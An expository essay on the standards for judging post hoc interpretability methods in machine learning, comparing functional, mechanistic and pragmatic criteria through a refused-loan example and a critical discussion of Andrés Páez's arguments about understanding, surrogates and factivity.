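# How post hoc interpretability methods should be judged: functional and pragmatic criteria

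## Post hoc explanations and the standards for judging them

Post hoc interpretability methods are methods for explaining a machine learning model's individual outputs or general behaviour after it has been trained. A bank might use one to find out why its model rated an applicant a bad risk, and a doctor might use one to see which symptoms led to a predicted diagnosis. These methods are now common, but researchers don't agree on what makes an explanation good. Some compare the explanation with the model's outputs, some compare it with the computation inside the model, and some look at what the explanation lets a particular person understand or do.

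### Why trained models are opaque

A model here is a mathematical function. In consumer lending, the input might be an applicant's income, debts and credit score, and the output might be an estimated probability of repayment. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and training automatically adjusts them until the outputs for past borrowers are close to what those borrowers did. Engineers choose the type of function, the data and the training procedure, but nobody writes the resulting rule.

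When a model has few parameters, people can often read its rule from them. Logistic regression multiplies each feature (each input variable) by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability, so people can inspect the weights. The models that do best on credit benchmarks are harder to read. They are mostly gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), their lead over logistic regression is large enough that lenders are unwilling to give it up. Neural networks can have billions of parameters, and an engineer can print out all of them and still have no idea why an applicant got her score. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms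 the network learns.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates two responses to this problem. One is to aim for transparency, which means being able to see how the model works. A person might be able to step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, give an intuitive meaning to each input and parameter, or at least prove that the training procedure settles on a single solution. Lipton calls the first of these simulatability, a word that in user studies usually means how well a person who has been given an explanation can predict the model's outputs. The credit-scoring company FICO aimed for transparency, and Lipton cites a 2011 technical report in which it gives interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. But a simple type of model does not guarantee transparency, since a linear model with thousands of features or a very deep decision tree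 may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

The other response is post hoc interpretation, which leaves the model unchanged and extracts further information from it afterwards. This is attractive because the lender keeps the accurate model. Lipton adds that the division between the two responses is not absolute. Methods for analysing the inside of a neural network belong to both sides, since people apply them after training but want to learn how the network works.

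### One refused loan, explained in several ways

*A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) includes an example that is useful for comparing the methods. A bank's model rejects an applicant who has a credit score of 580, earns $28,000 a year and owes $10,000.

A feature attribution gives each input a score for its part in that output. Here the scores are −0.35 for the credit score, −0.25 for income, −0.15 for debt and +0.10 for length of employment, which counted slightly in the applicant's favour. They come from SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP scores satisfy

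$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output for this application, $\phi_0$ is its average output and $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. To find $\phi_i$, SHAP measures how far the expected output moves when the value of feature $i$ becomes known, and averages that movement over every order in which the features could become known. If the applicant's four features were the only ones, the scores would add up to −0.65, and the model's output for this application would lie 0.65 below the average.

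LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), also gives each feature a score but computes it differently. It makes many altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a small linear model to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The linear model's weights are the explanation. For images, a common form of attribution is a saliency map, which marks the pixels where a tiny change would move the output most. If the loan model were a neural network, the same calculation would give a sensitivity for each box on the form.

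A counterfactual explanation describes a slightly different application that would have succeeded. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. For the applicant with a credit score of 580, a score of 640 might have been enough (the figure is invented). A program can find a counterfactual without access to the model's internals, by searching for the smallest change to the inputs that yields the desired output. There are usually several candidates, and Wachter and colleagues point out that the smallest change is not always the most useful one to hear about, because some variables are hard for the applicant to change.

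A surrogate decision tree approximates the whole model. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) generate many new inputs, label each with the black-box model's output, and grow a tree of yes/no questions from the results. A loan applicant could then trace a path down the tree, perhaps from "credit score under 600?" through "debt over a quarter of income?" to a refusal. How far to trust that path depends on the tree's fidelity, or how closely its outputs match the original model's. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), a fuller version of the same work, measures fidelity on test data not used to grow the tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), would call an account of the model's general patterns global, and the reasons for rejecting one particular loan local.

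If the model is a neural network, researchers can also split it into internal components, describe what each one does, and then test the description. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) examined a language model from the French company Mistral that was tasked with approving loans and setting interest rates, and produced heat maps of the neurons that respond most to race. The race signal also peaked sharply at the name of the applicant's university when it was Howard or BYU, so the network was detecting race from an indirect clue.

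Finally, a language model can explain its own output. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave three open models loan records from the American company LendingClub and asked for a probability of full repayment with a brief explanation. They also asked each model whether a given feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all, and compared the answers with SHAP scores for the same model. Google's Gemma-2-9B answered that the ratio of debt to income has a negative effect, but according to the SHAP scores, high ratios pushed its repayment estimates up. It isn't obvious which account is at fault, because the team estimated the SHAP scores from a sample of 250 loans, with only four random orderings of the features for each, and asked Gemma about the feature in general, not about a particular loan.

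### Three criteria for the same explanation

Suppose the bank wants to know whether the attribution of −0.35 to the credit score is a good explanation. It could replace the score of 580 with a more typical one, rerun the model and check whether the output changes by about as much as the attribution implies. This test uses a functional criterion, meaning that it compares the explanation with the model's input-output behaviour without considering the user. Many tests of this kind exist, and their results do not always agree.

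A mechanistic criterion compares the explanation with the computation inside the model. For instance, the bank's model might first combine credit score, income and debt into a single internal estimate of hardship, and then use only that estimate. Separate scores for the three features could then predict the model's outputs well but still misdescribe how it computes them.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) describes a case where the functional and mechanistic criteria lead to different conclusions. The language model Gemma-3-12B decided 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for the name, which was typically White in one and typically Black in the other. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names, and only 22 pairs got different decisions. Judged by its outputs, the model does not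 use race. But the average difference between its internal states for the paired applications grew through the layers until just before the last one. Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 approved applications with White names and added a multiple of this difference to the middle layers, which pushed the internal state towards the one typical of Black names. At the strongest setting, nearly all the approvals became refusals.

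That setting multiplied the difference by forty. The experiment therefore shows that the network carries information about race that can sway a decision, but leaves open whether it does so in ordinary use. A comparison of approval rates would have missed this information. But the mechanistic criterion is also hard to apply. When Tripathy and Buckmann examined the same network with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, they found none that corresponded to race. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of this kind of research, reports that the field has no accepted metrics for evaluating its methods, and that a central difficulty is distinguishing accounts of the real computation from stories people have imposed on it.

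A pragmatic criterion refers to a particular user and purpose. The refused applicant probably wants to know what to change, and −0.35 is little help because it doesn't show how many points the credit score would have to rise, whereas a counterfactual does. An auditor looking for discrimination needs evidence about many applicants and would get more out of a surrogate tree, or an internal analysis like Tripathy and Buckmann's. The bare scores may be useless even to bank staff. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* observes that neither loan officers nor applicants read a list of signed numbers, which is why a growing number of proposals use a language model to turn the numbers into prose. The prose is easier to take in, but it can be fluent without having much to do with the scores, and a fluent, ungrounded reason for refusing credit may persuade people better than the correct one. A bank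 that judged explanations only by customer satisfaction would have no way of noticing that they were ungrounded. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (2026) concludes that language models are better suited to narrating attributions from an established method than to replacing that method.

Individual methods often mix the criteria. LIME picks its explanation by solving

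$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the model, $g$ is a candidate explanation from the family $G$, and $\pi_x$ gives more weight to inputs near $x$. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the outputs of $g$ match those of $f$ in that neighbourhood, which is a functional matter. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity, and it is there for the sake of a reader. Ribeiro and colleagues write that interpretability depends on the audience: a machine learning practitioner may cope with a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies), while a layperson may prefer a few weighted features. Yet in their experiments the limit on the number of features is a constant, so the audience enters the calculation as a single fixed number.

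### The senses of "functional" and "pragmatic"

Both words have several meanings in this literature, and some disagreements turn out to be about which one is in play.

In psychology, functional understanding means understanding what a thing is for. A functional explanation of why an alarm clock beeps at seven is that its owner set it to wake her then. A mechanistic explanation would mention the circuit that connects the buzzer to its power source. Functional understanding of a model covers its purpose and how its outputs vary with its inputs. "Functional" can also describe a method or standard that deals only with input-output behaviour and not with purpose. The term "functional criterion" uses this second sense.

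Doshi-Velez and Kim use the word in yet another way, to describe how researchers run an evaluation. They distinguish three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task, for example loan officers deciding actual applications with and without explanations.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps human subjects but simplifies the task. Laypeople might see an explanation and a new application, and have to predict the model's output.
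- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. A formal proxy, such as the number of features in an explanation or the depth of a tree, stands in for its quality.

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend evaluating without human subjects mainly when experiments with people have already validated the type of explanation, when the method is still immature, or when such experiments would be unethical. This kind of evaluation, which they call functionally grounded, need not apply a functional criterion. For example, counting the questions in a surrogate tree requires no human subjects, but it doesn't compare the tree with the model, and a very short tree could be wrong about the model's outputs for most applicants. Conversely, asking laypeople to predict the model's outputs is a human-grounded test of whether they understand its input-output behaviour.

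"Pragmatic" often means relative to an audience. The same SHAP scores may be clear to a data scientist and meaningless to a loan applicant. The word can also mean useful for a task, and an explanation can be clear to its reader without being useful. For example, an applicant may understand that the bank refused her because she has only just started working, but she can do nothing about it except wait.

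More recently, "pragmatic" has also come to name a research strategy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It now guides its work with proxy tasks, which are objective tasks that give empirical feedback and track progress towards a larger goal, in this case the safe development of advanced AI. Such a task can be purely technical, such as testing whether a classifier built with an interpretability tool still works on unfamiliar data, and the tool can pass without any applicant or loan officer understanding anything.

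### Páez's proposal

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the philosopher Andrés Páez (2019) proposes that researchers first settle what it means for a person to understand a model, then judge explanatory methods by whether they produce that understanding. He thinks the best way to produce it is with a surrogate model, such as a decision tree or a linear approximation, which can give people objectual understanding of the black-box model, meaning a grasp of how the parts of the whole system depend on one another. Páez holds that surrogates are necessary for post hoc interpretability too, because understanding why the model made a particular decision (understanding-why) requires some of this grasp. He opposes what he calls the "purely functionalist approach", which tracks how outputs vary with inputs without examining the model's internals, and he accepts explanations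 that are not entirely true of the model.

Páez judges a surrogate by how well it fits the black-box model in accuracy and reliability, whether it comes with enough information about its limitations, and whether its intended users can comprehend it. He would therefore not accept an explanation just because users find it helpful. He also asks that a surrogate be as faithful to the original model as possible. The bank can begin to check this with an ordinary functional test, running the surrogate and the original on the same applications and comparing the outputs. A tree that applicants found easy to read, but that approved many people whom the bank's model refuses, would fail by Páez's standard as well as by a functional one. However, Páez does not think that a match between inputs and outputs is enough.

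## Whether knowing what a model does is enough

Páez objects that the functionalist approach leaves people with a limited kind of understanding. He bases this objection on a distinction from psychology.

### Functional and mechanistic understanding

Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, contrast functional understanding with mechanistic understanding, which concerns parts, processes and immediate causes. The owner of an alarm clock can predict that it will beep at seven, and tell whether it is working properly, without knowing whether it is electronic or pneumatic. To this extent her understanding doesn't depend on the mechanism, so it applies to alarm clocks of any construction. It may also mislead her about how much she knows. People overestimate how well they understand how devices such as helicopters and flush toilets work, and Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld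 report the suggestion that they mistake functional understanding for mechanistic understanding.

Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), in *Explanation and inference*, tested whether the type of explanation people give affects what they conclude about new cases. In their first experiment, 252 online participants each read about one invented organism or artifact. One was the narp, a plant whose speckled pattern is caused by the XP2 gene and attracts butterflies that pollinate it. Participants wrote a sentence explaining why narps have the pattern, then read about two other speckled plants. One had the same gene but used its speckles as camouflage, while the other had a different gene but attracted butterflies. Participants learned, for example, that the narp's pattern is dense, and rated on a nine-point scale how likely each of the other plants was to have a dense pattern. Across all items, people who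 had given a functional explanation rated the case with the shared function about 0.9 points higher than people who had not. Giving a mechanistic explanation had no significant effect on ratings of the case with the shared mechanism.

A second experiment, with 484 participants, supplied the explanations to test whether they caused the difference. The average rating for cases with a shared function was 6.07 after functional explanations and 5.69 after mechanistic ones, a small effect. Ratings for cases with a shared mechanism again did not differ significantly.

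Páez infers that a functional understanding of a model will help users conclude that similar inputs produce similar decisions. The experiments don't quite support this. Participants generalised to things with the same function, but both of the new plants had speckles, so the experiment did not compare similar cases with dissimilar ones. No participant had to predict a model's output. "Functional" here also refers to purpose, which SHAP scores leave out. An applicant can know that the bank's model is for predicting repayment without knowing how it would treat a higher income.

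Páez also calls functional understanding a different kind of understanding, because it has different content, supports different functions and feels different. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld list the same three differences but argue that none is enough to show a difference in kind. For instance, statistics supports inductive inferences and geometry supports deductive ones, yet people would not usually call them different kinds of knowledge. They argue firmly only that functional and mechanistic understanding have different objects. They tentatively suggest that the two also differ in kind, but for other reasons. One is that knowing what a clock is for lets us judge whether it works well, while knowing its causal processes does not.

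The psychological research therefore makes it plausible that people can know what a model does without knowing how it works, and may not notice the gap. It doesn't show that the gap matters, so Páez gives four other arguments to show that it does.

### Reliability when the data change

Páez argues that a record of accurate predictions does not justify trust, because future data may differ from the data on which engineers trained and tested the model, a problem known as dataset shift. He thinks people need some objectual understanding of the model to be confident that it has found patterns that will last.

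*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes a study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of neural networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. They found that many of the networks relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such a network could easily fail in a hospital that labels its X-rays differently. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that two models can behave identically even if one uses sound reasoning and the other uses brittle heuristics.

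Those two models, though, behave identically only on the inputs that someone has tried. If a new style of label makes one of them fail, their outputs differ on the new X-rays. A complete record of inputs and outputs would be enough to tell the models apart, if anyone had one. Knowing the mechanism is valuable because it helps people predict the outputs missing from the record they have.

According to Grote, transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to generalise well. Developers could instead guard against dataset shift by training on data so varied that hardly any later case is new, or by removing the misleading information from the images. He doubts that either would suffice alone in medicine, where privacy rules limit the supply of data and there are usually too many misleading variables to remove. Functional methods can also help to detect the fault. Researchers make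 some saliency maps by covering parts of an image and rerunning the network. Páez counts these maps as functional, and one could reveal that the network depends on the label in the corner. His argument is thus a good reason not to trust an accuracy score, but a weaker reason to reject functional explanations.

Explanations drawn from a network's internals also need to generalise. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that a model's sensitivity to a concept on particular inputs may not carry over to other data, and that different internal circuits can produce the same input-output behaviour. For example, researchers who traced how a network diagnosed this year's X-rays would still have to check their account on next year's.

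### Explanations tailored to their users

Páez also worries that methods aimed at functional understanding are more likely to be tailored to users' preferences and expectations, and so to oversimplify. Psychological research offers some support for this. In Lombrozo and Gwynne's first experiment, 193 of the 252 participants gave a functional explanation and only 91 gave a mechanistic one (some gave both). Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld cite studies in which adults who had to answer quickly accepted scientifically unwarranted purpose-based explanations.

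SHAP computes its scores without regard to what anyone expects, so people's preference for explanations that cite purposes is not a reason to distrust it. Surrogate models seem more likely to mislead, since a decision tree short enough for loan applicants to follow will probably leave out much of what the original model does. Páez admits that surrogates can give false assurances of comprehensibility. Comparing the tree's outputs with the original model's is one of the best protections, because the result doesn't depend on what users would like to hear.

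### Accountability for a harmful output

The third argument concerns responsibility. According to Páez, if a model makes an unexpected and harmful decision, nobody can settle who is guilty from its past accuracy alone. People need to understand why the model made that decision.

He is right about accuracy. A court that knows a model is correct for 95% of applicants still doesn't know why it refused this one. But the court can learn more from functional methods. Suppose an investigator reruns the refused application with only the name changed, and the model approves it. This would be strong evidence that the name made the difference, and the investigator would not have needed to look inside the model. She could still miss internal information about race of the kind that Tripathy and Buckmann found.

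Guilt also depends on what people did. A hospital that never tested its Covid-19 detector on images from its own machines is at fault, whatever happened inside the network. A surrogate may also be poor evidence in court. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), which deals with surrogates simple enough for non-experts, Páez points out that many surrogates can be equally accurate while using different features and weights. A bank could therefore choose the surrogate that gives the least embarrassing reason for its decision.

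### Trying out inputs

Many post hoc tools let users change an input and see what happens to the output. Páez denies that this amounts to genuine counterfactual reasoning, which is reasoning about what would have happened if things had been different. He argues that such reasoning draws on knowledge of how the model works, and that users who tinker with a model can form only generalisations with a very weak inductive base. He compares them to someone who knows only that greenhouse gases warm the Earth and so can't work out what an eruption as large as Krakatoa's would do to global temperatures.

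This is hard to reconcile with an earlier part of the same article, where he presents tinkering as a source of causal knowledge. He writes there that adjusting a lever or an input variable and watching the effects is a way to begin understanding a system, and that being able to bring the system into new desired states is a sign of understanding.

Querying a model also gives exact answers, which a surrogate does not guarantee. If the bank reruns the refused applicant's form with a credit score of 640 instead of 580 and the model approves it, then this model would have approved her with that score. Someone who knew every detail of the network would reach the same answer, but a surrogate tree might get it wrong.

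The applicant still doesn't know what the model would do with inputs she hasn't tried. Suppose it approves anyone whose score is at least 640, and also anyone who both earns at least $45,000 and owes less than $5,000. She tries a higher income and is refused. She then tries a lower debt with her real income and is refused again. She might well conclude that neither matters, although changing both would have got her the loan. A larger model has too many possible inputs to try them all. With 20 features that can each take ten values, there are $10^{20}$ possible applications, and running them all at a million queries a second would take about three million years. Changing one feature at a time covers only 180 alternatives to her own application.

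The strength of the inductive base therefore depends on who is querying the model. An applicant with three attempts has very little evidence, but an auditor who can run a million well-chosen queries is in much the same position as a scientist who infers a law from experiments. Páez concedes part of this in a footnote, accepting that developers can use such results as cumulative evidence for a hypothesis about which features matter most. He still considers a global explanation more systematic.

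These counterfactuals also may not describe anything an applicant can do. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI* (2024), criticises methods that change one variable and hold all the others constant, since in real life the variables affect one another. To earn more, the applicant may have to change jobs, which would shorten her length of employment, and the model takes that into account too. Nobody would find this connection by examining the network, because it is a fact about work. Páez accepts that simple surrogates do not supply this causal information either.

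### Whether surrogates avoid the objections

A surrogate $M$ of a model $f$ only has to match its outputs, so that $M(x)\approx f(x)$. Bastani, Kim and Bastani, for example, grow their tree from the black-box model's inputs and outputs without examining its internals. Páez complained in 2019 that many post hoc tools "do not even attempt to open the black box", and this procedure does not either. By his own description of the functional approach, the resulting tree is a functional explanation.

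A tree does improve on a handful of queries. It could contain a branch that combines income with debt, which would show the applicant the route to approval she missed. It also gives her a rule for inputs nobody has tried, which she lacked. But the rule is still inferred from sampled inputs, which are the same kind of evidence as her queries, though there are many more of them.

Dataset shift remains a problem. On unfamiliar data, the original model may make wrong predictions, and the tree may also misrepresent how the model behaves. A tree could at least alert people to a suspicious feature, but only if its features are meaningful to them. Páez requires this of his simple surrogates, which would exclude a tree that used individual X-ray pixels as features.

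### Marr's levels and Páez's later position

In his 2024 work on simple surrogates, Páez describes them with a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr published in 1982. Marr separated three levels at which one can analyse an information-processing system:

- The computational level concerns what the system computes and why.
- The algorithmic level concerns how it represents the information and the steps it takes.
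- The implementation level concerns the physical machinery.

An abacus and a pocket calculator can both add, so they match at the computational level, although their algorithms and hardware differ. Páez writes that a simple surrogate is related to its target only at the computational level. The surrogate contains no information about the target's algorithm or hardware.

His reason is that the surrogate and the target may be different types of algorithm and may not even use the same features, so he can't appeal to a shared structure. He thinks a surrogate is valuable for what people can do with it, such as drawing correct inferences about the target and getting the results they want from it. *Axe the X in XAI* borrows the idea of functional similarity from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. On this view, a surrogate has to resemble its target in the functions that interest its users, and how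 much causal detail it needs depends on the context.

Páez came to treat functional information as the content of objectual understanding, which is a considerable change from his earlier view. In 2019 he equated the mechanistic understanding of a decision with a local objectual understanding of the model, and contrasted both with functional understanding. In 2024 he said that users of local methods cannot reason counterfactually because they lack "functional information about the system", and he identified this lack with a lack of objectual understanding.

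He does not present this as a retraction, and he still cites the 2019 article for the conclusion that understanding one decision requires some understanding of the whole model. That conclusion can still hold, because a general pattern helps people in ways that isolated queries don't. The meaning of "functional" has also shifted somewhat, from the purpose of a model and the link between its inputs and outputs towards the roles that its features play together. But a surrogate with no information about the algorithm cannot supply the mechanistic understanding that the arguments about dataset shift and accountability called for, so those arguments no longer give him much reason to prefer surrogates to other functional methods. He also says that developers will want to intervene at the algorithmic and implementation levels, and that surrogates are clearly inadequate for this.

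*Axe the X in XAI* goes further and denies that a neural network contains a genuine mechanism, arguing that its processing is mathematical and not physical. If so, the mechanistic understanding that Páez wanted in 2019 was never available. The denial seems too strong, because Tripathy and Buckmann changed a language model's decisions by altering its internal state, and intervening on a part to see what changes is a standard way to study a mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites Páez's 2019 article as part of the push-back against the search for one true algorithm inside a network. This fairly describes his eventual position but omits his complaint about methods that explain a model without examining its internal workings.

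### Relying on tests instead of explanations

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether interpretability should be required at all. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report* (2022), she argues that the concept is unclear and hard to implement, and that people mostly want interpretability to serve other goals, such as fairness or privacy. In her view, they would do better to pursue those goals directly, with whatever tools work. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes her as saying that interpretability "serves as a means to an end, rather than being an end in itself". For example, a bank that wants to avoid discrimination could compare the model's decisions on paired applications, and a hospital that wants a dependable X-ray classifier could test it on its own patients.

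But a means can still be indispensable. An applicant deciding whether to contest a refusal needs to know the grounds for it, and a statistic about the bank's fairness won't provide them. It can also be hard to tell whether one has reached the goal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* makes this point about the proxy tasks that Google DeepMind's interpretability team now uses. Success on a proxy supports a stronger conclusion only if the evidence rules out internal explanations that would produce success on the proxy but failure on the real objective. The Covid-19 networks did well on a proxy, diagnostic accuracy on the available X-rays, partly by reading the labels.

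A related position is that doctors may rely on an opaque model if it has passed enough tests. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, discusses the demand that experts justify their recommendations with causal knowledge and the principles of their field, which medicine often fails to meet. *Designing for Complementarity* (2024) quotes the argument that the opacity of machine learning and its lack of causal insight are "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making". Grote, who attributes the position to London and to Durán and Jongsma (2021), explains it as a call for consistency. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands if the drugs' reliability and clinical benefit are established, so on this view they should judge models by the same standard.

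Durán's version, computational reliabilism, requires more than a good test score. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed it for computer simulations and named four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), a later version also includes the social processes through which communities come to accept a system. *Beyond transparency* (2025) presents the theory as externalist, meaning that a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer cannot inspect the process.

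Páez objects that reliability has no explanatory value for a single prediction. If a program identifies cats very reliably, we have reason to expect that its latest answer is correct, but we do not learn how it reached that answer. A reliabilist can agree, because reliabilism is about when we may believe an output, not about how to explain it. Páez allows that the owners and users of a system that recommends books or films may be content with accurate results, since the stakes are too low to justify looking for mechanisms.

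Grote's objection that the comparison with drugs fails is more damaging. Findings about a model's performance transfer to new settings less dependably than findings from randomised drug trials, and a different camera or way of labelling the data can make a model less accurate. Hospitals could respond by testing each model locally and retesting it whenever conditions change. This would be expensive, but it would not require anyone to understand the mechanism.

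Local testing would not help a doctor who suspects that the output in front of her is wrong. *Data over dialogue* (2025), which names Durán and Jongsma among its opponents, argues that opacity makes it harder for clinicians to test outputs against their own knowledge and experience. A radiologist who knows only that a model is 95% accurate can't tell whether its diagnosis of a particular patient is wrong. If she can see that the model based the diagnosis on a text marker, she can disregard it. This argument assumes that explanations help people catch such errors, which only experiments with users can establish. Requiring explanations could also mean using a less accurate model, and *Data over dialogue* acknowledges that any preference for less accurate models carries risks to patients' health.

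## Whether an explanation must be true of the model

A surrogate can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model reaches them. Whether it explains the model depends on how true an explanation must be. Factivity is the requirement that an explanation, or the basis of a person's understanding, be true. Páez accepts this requirement for explanations but argues that nobody can meet it for an opaque model. This is one of his main reasons for asking researchers to aim at understanding instead.

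### Truth in the deductive-nomological schema

The philosopher Carl Hempel gave the requirement a precise form in his deductive-nomological model of explanation ("nomological" means concerning laws). To explain an event, on this account, is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts:

$$\begin{array}{l} L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_n \\ C_1, C_2, \ldots, C_m \\ \hline E \end{array}$$

The $L$s are laws, the $C$s describe the circumstances, and $E$ describes the event. Suppose a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. The law is that light travels in straight lines, the circumstances are the pole's height and the sun's angle of 45 degrees above the horizon, and the length of the shadow follows by trigonometry. Every premise has to be true, so someone who deduced the right length from a wrong height and a wrong angle would not have explained it, even though the argument was valid.

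In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) use the flagpole to illustrate a well-known fault in the schema. The height of the pole follows just as validly from the length of the shadow, though the shadow doesn't explain the height. Páez says that philosophers now regard Hempel's model as of only historical interest. But he thinks that later theories, apart from pragmatic ones, also require explanations to be true. Without that requirement, he argues, we would have to accept the phlogiston theory, which explained burning by the release of a substance that doesn't exist.

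A surrogate tree fits the schema quite well. One of its paths can serve as the law that "the model refuses everyone with a credit score under 600 and a debt over a quarter of their income." Combined with the facts that the applicant has a score of 580, earns $28,000 and owes $10,000, this law implies that the model refuses her. But if the model approves even one person of this kind, the law is false and the argument is not an explanation in Hempel's sense. Páez accepts this consequence and writes that anyone who treats surrogates as explanations has to sacrifice factivity at the outset.

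### The argument for aiming at understanding

The argument in Páez's 2019 article has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation must be true.
2. Nobody can give a true explanation of an opaque model's decision.
3. Understanding does not require everything it rests on to be true.
4. Researchers should therefore aim at understanding, and can use tools that are partly false to produce it.

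The claim about understanding is most controversial when applied to a single event. According to Páez, virtually all epistemologists think that understanding-why is factive, even if they relax the requirement for objectual understanding. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a man believes that vandals burned down his house when faulty wiring actually caused the fire, so he clearly does not understand why it burned down. Páez responds with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newtonian physics is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that this prevents her from understanding the collapse.

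Both examples are convincing, and they are compatible. For an object moving at 30 metres a second, relativity changes Newton's figure for its kinetic energy by less than one part in a hundred trillion, which has no bearing on which beam failed. The man with the burnt house is wrong about what caused the fire, which is what he wants to know. If the engineer had blamed the wrong beam, she would have been no better off than he is. The bridge example therefore shows that an explanation can rest on a false theory, but not that it can be wrong about the cause. This is close to the view of moderate factivists, who require only the central propositions to be true. A surrogate could simplify a great deal and still meet their standard, but not if it attributed the decision to the applicant's debt when the model had not used that information. It would then be wrong about the cause, as the story about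 the vandals is.

### Whether complexity can make a model unexplainable

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that opaque models do have true explanations, because making an explanation more complex never stops it from being an explanation. If an event follows from a law and some observations, it still follows when we replace the law with several more detailed laws that jointly entail it. For example, we can explain why a steel bearing rolls towards a magnet by saying that magnets attract ferrous metals, or we can bring in friction, the induced force and the laws of motion. The longer explanation is harder to follow, but it is still a deduction from laws.

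Erasmus and colleagues apply this to a neural network that sorts mammograms by breast density. The network has 18 layers and was trained on 41,479 images. In clinical use, it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time across four categories. To explain why it classified an image as dense, they would list the network's weights and connections, add the numbers that encode the image, and deduce the output. A standard network of this design has about 11 million weights, so the list would be useless to a radiologist. Erasmus and colleagues accept that an explanation can be too complex to understand. They define interpretation as turning an explanation into another one that people can understand more easily.

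Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* that Erasmus and colleagues' thesis is either trivial or false. If an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, then every output trivially has one. If it is a true description that somebody can give, he thinks neural networks often don't have one. Erasmus and colleagues mean a description that scientists can give, so they need to answer the charge that their thesis is false.

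He argues in part that a list of weights isn't a law, because Hempel required laws to be general and the list describes one particular artefact. Schuster and Boge also doubt that a network instantiates a law, and add that the proposal has little to do with what researchers in explainable AI do. The point about laws is a good objection to calling the list a deductive-nomological explanation. However, the list still determines what the network would do with images it has never received, as a law would, and it can be a true description of the network without being a law.

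### Reading a network's weights

Páez also argues that nobody could know whether the list was true, because without direct access to the hidden layers nobody can verify the weights. This is wrong about anyone who has the model. Engineers call the middle layers hidden because they connect only to other layers. Their weights are stored in a file, and anybody can print out those of an openly released model. Outsiders often can't do this with a commercial model because the owner keeps it secret.

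A very small network shows what the holder can do. Let $x_1$ be an applicant's yearly income and $x_2$ her debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and suppose the network approves her if $s$ is at least 4, where

$$s = 2\max(0,\;x_1-x_2)\;-\;\max(0,\;x_2-1)$$

Each "max" is a hidden unit, which outputs zero unless the quantity inside it is positive. An applicant who earns $28,000 and owes $10,000 gets $2\times1.8-0=3.6$, so the network rejects her application. This calculation is a complete and true account of how the network computed the decision.

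Páez supports his claim with the problem of identifiability. A model is identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its parameters, and neural networks usually are not. For example, we could replace the first term of the equation with $\max(0,\,2x_1-2x_2)$, and $s$ would stay the same for every possible applicant, so nobody could determine from any amount of data which version the bank is running. But the bank can find out by reading the weights in the model's file. The problem therefore limits only what people can infer about the weights from data.

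The training that produced a network for screening loan applicants could also have produced others that are equally accurate on past borrowers but treat some new applicants differently. A true explanation of why this network refused someone may therefore reveal little about whether she is a bad risk.

Páez's further reason, given in 2019, was that engineers introduce randomness when they select data, train networks and evaluate them. That makes it hard to predict which network they will end up with. Once the weights are fixed, though, an ordinary classifier always gives the same output for the same input. In discussing statistical explanations in *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez concedes that a trained model does not behave randomly.

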